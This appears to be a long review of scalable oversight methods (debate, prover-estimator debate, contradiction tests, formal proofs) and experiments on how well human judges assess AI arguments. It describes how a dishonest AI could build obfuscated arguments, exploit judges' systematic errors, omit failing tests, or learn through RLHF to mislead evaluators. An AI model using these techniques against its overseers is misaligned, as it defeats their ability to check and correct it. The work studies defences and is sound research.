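There are good theoretical reasons to expect agreement on factual questions. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians start with the same credences, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those current credences must be equal. People with different starting points can also converge if they keep seeing the same evidence. Suppose one engineer is 50% confident that a program is safe and another only 1%, and they watch the same tests, which a safe program always passes and an unsafe one passes half the time. After seven passes they are 99% and 56% confident. After twenty, both are more than 99.9% confident. This assumes that they agree about how often an unsafe program would pass, and that nobody has selected the tests.

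Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, do not assume that people would agree even on reflection. "Axiom of Rational Convergence" is their name for the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would all reach one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They think much of the writing on AI alignment relies on this axiom, and they compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace without contradiction.

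Leibo and colleagues argue that the standards of evidence people use to judge facts are social norms. Communities differ over whether to trust experiments, deduction, sacred texts, elders or a consensus reached in discussion. People also depend heavily on knowledge they have inherited without understanding why it works. Leibo and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably tell which of their own beliefs rest on standards that other cultures share.

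This is a fair challenge to the two engineers' agreement, since they agreed from the start about what a passed test meant. It gives much less reason to think that people who kept examining the bank's accounts would disagree forever about whether money was missing. Leibo and colleagues themselves separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. *Position* (2026), a paper on which goals AI should have, notes that people can check accuracy against the outside world today, but can't check a prediction of what humanity would want in the same way. The engineer's main difficulty with facts is that she may have to decide before the decisive evidence arrives.

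Leibo and colleagues also distrust long abstract arguments, in which an error can stay hidden even when every step looks sound. If each step has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that the overseer would miss, a hundred-step argument has only a 37% chance of containing no such errors. They think it prudent for outsiders to be harder to convince when an argument is longer.

### Whether people would agree about values

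One reason to hope for moral agreement is that many disagreements involve mistakes. Fred's wish to kill Steve, for example, disappears once he understands his own motives. Some people think everyone else is too rotten for this to work. Yudkowsky replies that their disgust at a bad future also comes from a human mind, and that extrapolation would draw on that disgust. People may also agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons. In his later work, Rawls hoped that followers of different religions and philosophies could support the same political principles, each for their own reasons.

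Leibo and colleagues doubt that most disagreements about values come from mistakes. For example, some people think fairness means equal shares, while others think it means giving more to those who need more or to those who worked harder. Leibo and colleagues say some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. Nobody has observed ideal conditions, so this evidence can't show what would happen under them, but it puts some burden of proof on those who predict agreement. Leibo and colleagues would rather ask how people can live together, and they look to courts, legislatures and habits of compromise to manage conflicts that argument will not end.

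What a person would reject on reflection depends heavily on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that if there are, the correct view may be too alien to motivate people. If there are none, they see little reason for people with different starting points to reach the same view. Forethought's summary of their argument, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives the example that people who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to decide exactly which experience is best. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, also does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint.

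Many of an overseer's questions mix facts and values. Whether the program is safe enough to release, for example, depends on how often it will lose money and how much loss the bank should tolerate. An AI that couldn't mislead the engineer about how often the program will lose money could still persuade her to tolerate more loss, and she might never reject that change on reflection. She can guard against this by writing down an acceptable loss before the AI presents its case, and by letting the bank's customers or regulators help set it.

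## Debate and contradiction tests as protection for a fallible judge

An engineer who can't find the flaw in an AI's argument can have a second AI look for it, so she doesn't have to work out alone what the first one left out. But she still has to decide which AI is right, and both may be able to predict the mistakes she tends to make.

### One line through a large argument

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems each state an answer to a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Neither system has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer.

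"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments instead of covering every advantage of each place. If both sides always choose their best reply, the result of that line shows who would win if the whole tree were explored.

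Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example closer to the bank engineer's work in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

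A debate can shrink some disputes quickly. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below one million. She states the total and the number in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two halves add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half is also wrong, so Bob points to a wrong half and Alice has to divide it again. After twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

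Debate's central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues proved that this can hold in an idealised setting, but they treat it as a claim that researchers have to test in each setting.

### What the complexity result assumes of the judge

The proof replaces the human with a computer procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Without help, *H* can answer only fairly easy questions. If one AI may supply evidence *x*, the answer to question *q* is yes when

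∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

that is, when some *x* makes *H* accept. This covers puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the condition becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

so Alice needs a statement that convinces *H* whatever Bob replies. With more turns, the formula alternates between the two players. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Finding out may take an enormous search, but a judge who knows the rules can watch one perfectly played game and count the score.

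The theorem requires a reliable judge, though not an intelligent one. The judge, *H*, is a procedure chosen to suit the problem, and it never misjudges a finished debate. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. If *H* made mistakes on certain endings, a dishonest debater would steer the debate towards one of them. Irving and colleagues describe the result as only an analogy for debates before human judges.

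A human judge must also rule against a debater who loses a single point, even if her other points still look good. Otherwise Alice could abandon each lie when Bob exposed it and move to the next, and a short debate would no longer test her whole argument. Human debating contests do almost the opposite, since speakers lose marks for leaving any of the other side's points unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might see Alice caught in one misleading statement and still believe another that had persuaded him.

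Random events make lying easier. Suppose a bank's computers have a 10% chance of failing in any week, and Alice forecasts a failure in each of the next eight weeks. A failure in any one week is plausible, so a judge who looks at a single week finds nothing wrong, but eight in a row have a probability of one in 100 million. Bob can sometimes point to a total that looks absurd, as he could here, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such a total always exists. They also had no natural set of rules for debating questions about random events.

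### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither can say where. They call this an obfuscated argument and noticed the problem while people were debating physics questions.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that it has factors but not what they are. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of these statements must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors, which could take far more computing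 power than he has. If he guesses, his opponent splits the range he chose in two, and he faces the same problem again.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They worry more about arguments in ordinary language, and they describe how a debater could make one. She picks a claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that her answer follows from this claim, then defends the claim with others like it. If her answer is wrong and she uses ten such claims, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. But she doesn't know which are false, so her opponent can't find out from her. The AI that proved what would follow if the payment program locked its accounts correctly was using claims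 of this kind.

A judge who distrusts long arguments that nobody can fully check will also distrust honest ones, since honest arguments can be long too. A mistake in any one of many steps can ruin such an argument. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and is either entirely correct or wrong in exactly one place. If it is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. If she was 50% confident in the argument beforehand and finds nothing wrong, she should now be 50.3% confident.

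She therefore has no good rule for arguments that nobody has refuted. If she accepts them, a persuader can win with a false claim as well as a true one, which is the failure a contradiction test is designed to detect. If she rejects them, she also rejects many true conclusions. Barnes and Christiano conclude that she can trust an argument only if it is small enough that someone could find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would defeat it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert can often be 90% sure of something for good reasons, such as long experience, but be unable to explain those reasons in steps a layperson could check.

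One response is to make the debaters write everything out. Under the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater can win with limited computing, but the programmer in the code-review example would have to document how and why every part of the code works. Debate then loses much of the efficiency that made it attractive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI can become impossibly long when written in a form that people can judge.

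### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the critic's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim up in turn, and they continue until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer.

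Suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument with ten parts. Exactly one part is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice can score only by finding a probability that is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. Whichever part she picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is only 10 percentage points too low. If she repeats this at the next level, his figure will be off by about 1 percentage point. She therefore scores almost nothing, even though Bob never located the flaw.

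The rules also need to stop Bob from rejecting everything, which they do partly by comparing his probabilities with each other. If he gives a claim a 20% chance but his figures for its parts imply 60%, Alice earns points by saying 20% was too low. He can avoid this by doubting the parts as well, but in the last round a person answers a question directly, and Bob loses points if he doubted a correct answer. The points at stake grow each round, so catching him late makes up for what Alice lost earlier.

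Bob has one way out. He can spread a large doubt about the conclusion so thinly over the parts that each figure is only slightly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume *stability*. Suppose each part has at most a probability δ of coming out wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability

ρ × δ

of coming out wrong, however the errors in different parts are related.

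They give the example of an argument that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a critic has to discredit a quarter of the favourable ones to remove the majority. When each favourable study has at most a 5% chance of being discredited, the majority has at most a 20% chance of disappearing, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten necessary steps is less stable. A 10% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong, so ρ is 10. Bob could say about ten true steps what he said about the obfuscated argument, and Alice would struggle to earn points from either.

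The rules favour rejecting unstable arguments. Stability affects whether an honest prover can win with a true claim, but an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover even without it. The overseer therefore misses some true conclusions but keeps her protection against false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this suits human judgement, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many uncertain claims.

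Stability also affects how many debates training needs before it gets a useful signal. With *d* levels of argument, the number is roughly ρ*ᵈ*. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the proven limit on how much more contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each step. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him uses the right answers, which nobody has during training.

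The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate. It also assumes that people's answers in the last round are correct. If they aren't, Alice and Bob will both learn to predict the mistakes.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

A majority vote can remove random mistakes but not systematic errors, which most people make on the same questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), discusses a possible defence. The defence assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of some collection of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

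Alice again argues for a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob may now choose up to a fraction ε of the questions in the collection and replace the human's answers to them with anything he likes. If Alice's claim is false, he can correct exactly the answers that people get wrong and beat her as if the judge made no mistakes. If her claim is true, he can use his replacements to attack her, so she needs an argument that doesn't depend on a few answers. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim survives every choice Bob could make.

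If the collection has 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he replaces that one and wins. If she has 21 separate reasons and a majority is enough, he can remove ten and she still has eleven.

The protection depends on which questions people count when they measure ε. Suppose the bank has a record of a million ordinary questions about software, and its engineers answer 99% of them correctly, which leaves 10,000 they get wrong. If a debate includes only twenty questions, all of them could come from those 10,000, and the engineers would get every one wrong. This would almost never happen if someone picked the twenty at random, but the debaters pick them, and training rewards them for finding questions on which the judge is easy to mislead. A debate about payments that arrive at the same instant might consist entirely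 of such questions.

The bank could let Bob replace the answers to 1% of ordinary questions. He could then replace all twenty answers in this debate, which protects the bank against a false claim but also prevents Alice from proving a true one. Alternatively, the bank could let him replace the answers to 1% of the kind of questions that debates actually ask. But the engineers' record on ordinary questions is no evidence that they make so few mistakes on debate questions. UK AISI points out that developers can always find out which questions trained debaters ask by watching them debate. The developers would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

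Readers of the proposal raised a related worry about specialised subjects. One imagined replacing the human with a source that always correctly reports whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to use it to show that one program stops. Answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the source's answers, so Bob can replace them all, and Alice can win only if she could already prove it without the source. The payment program might have the same problem if fewer than 1% of ordinary questions concern payments.

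Another difficulty is choosing ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. If they rechecked 300 random answers and found no mistakes, the bank could be about 95% confident that the error rate on questions of that kind was below 1%, provided that the experts didn't share the engineers' blind spots. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. That would show how cautious the system could be while remaining useful, which may be less cautious than the bank needs.

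The rule is also hard to carry out, because a list of all the questions on which Bob wants to overrule the human could be enormous. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, one question at a time and with no memory of the others, whether to overrule the human. Testing the copy on random questions would show whether it overruled the human too often. But the copy would need a good plan for the whole argument in advance, and UK AISI does not know how to remove that requirement.

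### Can the same rules prove both sides?

Barstad's contradiction test is meant to find bad rules of argument by trying to abuse them. Barstad would have people review pieces of argument in isolation. These pieces form a network, in which each one states an assumption or draws one conclusion from earlier pieces. Reviewing one small step might take an hour, and a full network could be far too large for people to review, so Barstad would mostly rely on software that predicts their answers.

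A scoring rule then combines the predictions. It might give extra weight to reviewers who are hard to fool, penalise unclear terms, or allow only a short list of argument forms in which the AI fills in the blanks. It might also prefer conclusions that several independent lines of argument support. Barstad compares this to setting conditions for a magician, who knows many tricks but is much easier to catch if the audience supplies the cup and ball and films everything in slow motion.

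To test a rule for scoring arguments, developers ask an AI for the highest-scoring argument it can build on each side of a claim. If both score well, the rule has what Barstad calls "wiggle room", and at least one high score went to a bad argument. Developers can discover this without knowing which side is right. Other AI systems could search for better rules and earn points for finding ones with less wiggle room.

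The rules must also earn points for what Barstad calls "reach", the range of questions on which at least one side can get a high score. Otherwise the highest-scoring rule would be one that rejects every argument. Some invented results for 1,000 questions about a payment program show the trade-off.

| Rule | Only one side can score well | Both sides can | Neither side can | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
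| Allow anything that reviewers find convincing | 300 | 650 | 50 | 950 |
| Allow only precisely defined terms | 450 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Allow only proofs that a computer has checked | 100 | 0 | 900 | 100 |

The strictest rule leaves no wiggle room, but it gives no answer to nine questions out of ten, possibly including whether to release the program. Barstad thinks low wiggle room might be achievable in mathematics and computer science but hard to achieve elsewhere.

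A rule must pass the test, but passing isn't enough, because the rule can still favour one side. For example, a rule that gives high scores only to arguments for releasing software would pass perfectly, since no argument against release could win. Barstad tries to exclude such rules by requiring every rule to be short and general, and by not letting any part of a rule depend on what the argument is about. He would also compare the permitted rules with each other, to see whether one lets a claim win while another lets its denial win. He would then check high-scoring arguments against facts that people can safely look up but the AI doesn't know.

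These precautions are more convincing against a bias that an AI plants in the rule than against one that comes from the reviewers. Barstad argues that a rule that is reliable in general but fails on a few chosen topics should take more code than one without such exceptions. But a rule needs no extra code to reproduce a mistake that nearly all reviewers make. Every permitted rule relies on the same kind of people, so all the rules could favour the same wrong answer, and the check against known facts would miss it if it concerned something nobody can look up yet.

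The test also assumes that the AI tries equally hard on both sides. If it deliberately builds a weak case against release, a bad rule will look good. Barstad leaves open how to ensure equal effort. The predictions are another weak point. The obvious way to test whether software can predict people's reactions to an AI's arguments is to show people the arguments, and Barstad wanted to limit that exposure.

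### Whether good arguments may contradict each other

Steiner, who had objected that debate and similar methods reward whatever people find convincing, was not persuaded by Barstad's proposal. He rejected the idea that good arguments should be able to convince people only of conclusions that are consistent with each other. He thought Barstad's rules would forbid what thoughtful advisers often do, which is to give an argument for a plan and then a good argument against it. In his view, people's ability to evaluate arguments is not a source of truth, even under carefully arranged conditions. He thought an AI should treat arguments as drafts to work with and would have to deal with contradictions among them.

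Barstad replied that an argument can convince someone either by moving them somewhat or by firmly demonstrating that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Two arguments of the first kind can point in opposite directions without either being defective. If one triples the odds of a claim and the other halves them, someone who started at 50% should end up at 60%. The contradiction test is for arguments of the second kind. If an AI can firmly demonstrate both a claim and its denial from assumptions that the reviewers accept, something has gone wrong. Barstad added that a network can still explore tentative ideas by showing what would follow from an assumption without asserting that the assumption is true.

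This answers the complaint about arguments for and against, but it limits what the test can do. Barstad didn't know how many questions firm arguments could settle. He imagined arguments that an AI design was safe in which more than 99.9% of the steps were firm and a few were softer. An overseer shown such an argument would have to check the softer steps most carefully, because a thousand valid deductions about a program do not show that it is safe if the remaining step wrongly assumes that any program meeting a formal condition is safe to use.

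### A proof that a computer has checked

Mathematics is the most favourable case for Barstad's idea, and AI systems now produce mathematics that few people could check unaided. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Anthropic's version has a 70-page paper. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it also has about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

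The conjecture concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have longer formulas, and again the two differ only in their signs. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof rules out anything similar for the permanent. A calculation that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least

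2^(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)))

of them for a table with *n* rows, where Ω means "at least some constant times". As *n* grows, this overtakes every polynomial.

A reader can accept this without trusting Claude, following the paper or searching the 73,000 lines for a hidden flaw. An obfuscated argument can't hide a flaw in its length here, because Lean checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. A persuader also couldn't get Lean to accept a proof of VP = VNP from the same definitions and assumptions, unless Lean or its underlying mathematics were inconsistent. Lean can also handle the long chains of necessary steps that prover-estimator debate handles badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with Lean for mathematical claims and debate for the rest. Without such checks, an early version of their own main theorem contained an error that three of them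 later found and fixed.

Lean can't check whether the theorem it verified is the one the reader cares about. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) considers this a greater concern than bugs in Lean itself, and mentions a paper by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen which argues that a Lean formalization does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. A difference between the proofs may be harmless if the formal one proves the right statement, but it is more serious if the statements differ, because Lean has then verified a different theorem.

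For VP ≠ VNP, the reader should check how the Lean files define a calculation. Fortnow's definition lets a calculation reuse intermediate results any number of times. If the formal definition forbade this, Lean would be verifying a weaker theorem about a more restricted kind of calculation. She should also check which number systems the theorem covers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the result about the permanent excludes systems of "characteristic 2". In these, 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. The title of Anthropic's paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", is consistent with this exclusion because a different quantity can separate VP from VNP in those systems, but a reader who took the title to mean that the permanent is always hard would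 be wrong. Finally, she should check that the files don't assume something the proof was supposed to establish.

This is still far less work than checking the whole proof, though it takes someone who understands the definitions. Formal proofs can also be hard to produce, which limits where they can be used. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step that he left out of his own account of a proof because it was so obvious, but that would be very complicated to write in Lean. But before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result he had given as an example of the difficulty. As AI systems take over more of this work, writing formal proofs may become less of an obstacle than deciding what to prove.

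The engineer would face that decision if the bank asked for a Lean proof about its payment program. Suppose the AI proves that no transfer changes the total money in all the accounts. The proof is valid, but a program that sends every payment to the wrong customer would satisfy the same theorem. If the AI chooses the theorem, it can steer her by proving one that the faulty program satisfies. She can write the requirements herself before she sees any proof, and then reward a second AI for writing a program that meets all of them and still loses a customer's money. If the second AI succeeds, she can run its program on a few test accounts and see where the money went.

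## How well people judge answers they cannot check

The theorems about debate assume that a person answers the last, simplest question correctly. To see how people do in practice, researchers ask questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, and let someone better informed argue for an answer. Most of these experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the experimenter assigned. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would do no better than chance.

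### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. Writers who knew a story argued for two answers, one right and one wrong. Reading both arguments did not help people who hadn't read the whole story choose the right answer.

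Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a reply to each argument. Their 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could look at the story and at short extracts from it. With only a weak incentive to abstain when unsure, they chose the right answer 75% of the time without arguments and 72% with arguments and replies, a difference that could be chance. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement, since two raters gave the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average.

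Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with questions from the same collection. Nineteen people, most of them student debaters at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge never saw the story but could ask questions and decide when to stop. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser.

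The two teams ran their debates differently. Parrish and colleagues' judges could learn a lot by skimming the text, so the arguments could add less. Michael and colleagues' judges had only the arguments to go on, and before most debates they gave each answer about an even chance. They could also keep a debate going until they understood the dispute. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could expose the other's lies.

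Genuine quotations matter too, but they don't explain the whole difference. Extracts had already improved accuracy in the single-turn experiment, so the two-turn experiment included them for everyone and measured only what the arguments added. In Michael and colleagues' study, single advisers quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but judges still did worse with single advisers. An adviser can quote accurately and leave out the passage that matters, as the AI did when it hid three failed tests from the bank engineer. In 52% of judges' mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to get the key evidence from them.

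More skilled arguers can make debate look better and a single adviser look worse. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% of the time with a single adviser. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Dishonest human advisers, by contrast, fooled the judge 40% of the time. A single AI adviser may therefore have seemed safe in 2023 only because it was bad at deception.

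In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, and selected its most persuasive arguments. The judges again could not read the story, but they saw verified quotations from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In separate tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the verdicts more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

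### Judges who already have an opinion

An overseer may well have firm beliefs about the system she is judging, whereas nobody has firm beliefs about the plot of a story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether scientific claims about the disease were true. The AI model GPT-4o argued from relevant sources over three rounds, and the judges could question it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%. Most of the difference between the two methods came from people with mainstream views, who became noticeably less accurate with the single adviser. Sceptics also did better with debate than with a single adviser, but that difference could be due to chance.

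In the single-adviser sessions, when the adviser contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge gave up the right answer 51% of the time. When it rightly contradicted a judge who had been wrong, the judge switched 75% of the time. The adviser was more persuasive when it was right, but it misled judges often enough that this process would do badly on a contradiction test.

Judges also became too confident. The Brier score averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. Someone who answered "50%" to every question would score 0.25.

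*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 507 people and a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Each person judged one question about a little-known scientific or technical development, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed might judge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither had a hidden text to reveal.

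Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51% to 49% with a single adviser. But the 58% is 53 of 92 people, a sample small enough that the true figure could plausibly lie between 47% and 68%. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve. Debate does seem to correct mistaken beliefs, but it is less clear that these judges ended up much better than chance.

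Carro and colleagues also combined individual verdicts by majority vote. The majority verdict was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, and giving confident judges more weight brought accuracy to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. Judges' confidence was informative but too high. Those who put their confidence at 85% or more, just over a quarter of the sample, were right 75% of the time.

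| Experiment with human judges | What the judge lacked | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Time to read the story | 72% | 75% with extracts but no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 84% | 74% with a single adviser |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The story | 78% | 80% with a single adviser |
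| Khan and colleagues | The story | 88% | 78% with a single adviser, 60% alone |
| Rahman and colleagues | The scientific sources | 70%, up from 63% | 60%, down from 61% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 58%, up from 41% | 49%, down from 51% |

The questions differ too much to compare the rows directly, but the highest scores came from debates about a hidden story that the debaters could quote. The bank engineer is in a similar position when two AIs disagree about what the program does and can quote its code to her. When they have nothing to quote that she can trust, her position is closer to that of the judges in the last row.

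### An adviser who is usually right

Real AI systems are usually right, rather than arguing for the wrong answer half the time. Their users know this, and the knowledge can itself mislead them when they judge an answer. *Confirmation bias* (AAAI 2026) tested how people handle such an adviser.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also had a list of suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into. People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, people without them 74%, and GPT-4 75%, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

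The research helped people slightly to tell good answers from bad. They still moved towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. Their confidence in wrong answers rose when they first saw them and again after the research. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. The topics were hard enough that a beginner could easily miss a contradiction. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% were likely to lead a beginner towards the right answer.

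In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted freely with the older GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also saw one argument for each answer. The AI alone was right 75% of the time.

*Confirmation bias* also re-examines a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI beat both the AI and people working alone. On the factual questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the AI, and worse the longer they talked. They may have answered what they knew and accepted the AI's word on the rest. That strategy improves the score without catching any of the AI's mistakes on questions the person can't answer.

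Beating an adviser who is wrong half the time is therefore a fairly easy test. It is harder for an oversight method to beat simply accepting the answer of an AI that argues for what it believes. *Confirmation bias* reports that no published experiment was known in which human judges had passed this harder test with a leading model as the adviser. The experiments of Rahman and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues didn't test this, because both assigned the side the adviser argued. The test also gets harder as AI improves. If the bank's AI is right about 99 programs in 100, an engineer who approves everything will almost always be right but will never stop the faulty program.

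### When training rewards approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens to wrong answers when developers train a model to win approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard form of such training. The researchers did not instruct the models to deceive anyone. For reading questions, they rewarded answers according to an automatic score that imitated human ratings. For programming problems, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

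Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved the trained models' answers more often.

| Task | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | After training |
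|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, reward based on general user preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. People did not try less hard, either. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on the correct answers instead, the model's mistakes fooled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

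After such training, an overseer's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose half of all programs are correct and a student approves 80% of the correct ones. At the experiment's error rates, a program the student approved would have a 73% chance of being correct before the training and a 63% chance after it.

The models were small and are now old, and the judges had limited time, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems or to an engineer with more time. The failure may also be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads this activity and had detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

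### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often have a weaker AI judge a stronger one. AI judges' results can differ a lot from people's, even in the same study. On questions about stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues' AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% with a single adviser and 48% alone, well below the human figures. On COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged debates about as well as people did. When it played a person with a particular background and beliefs, it did better than people (79% against 70%).

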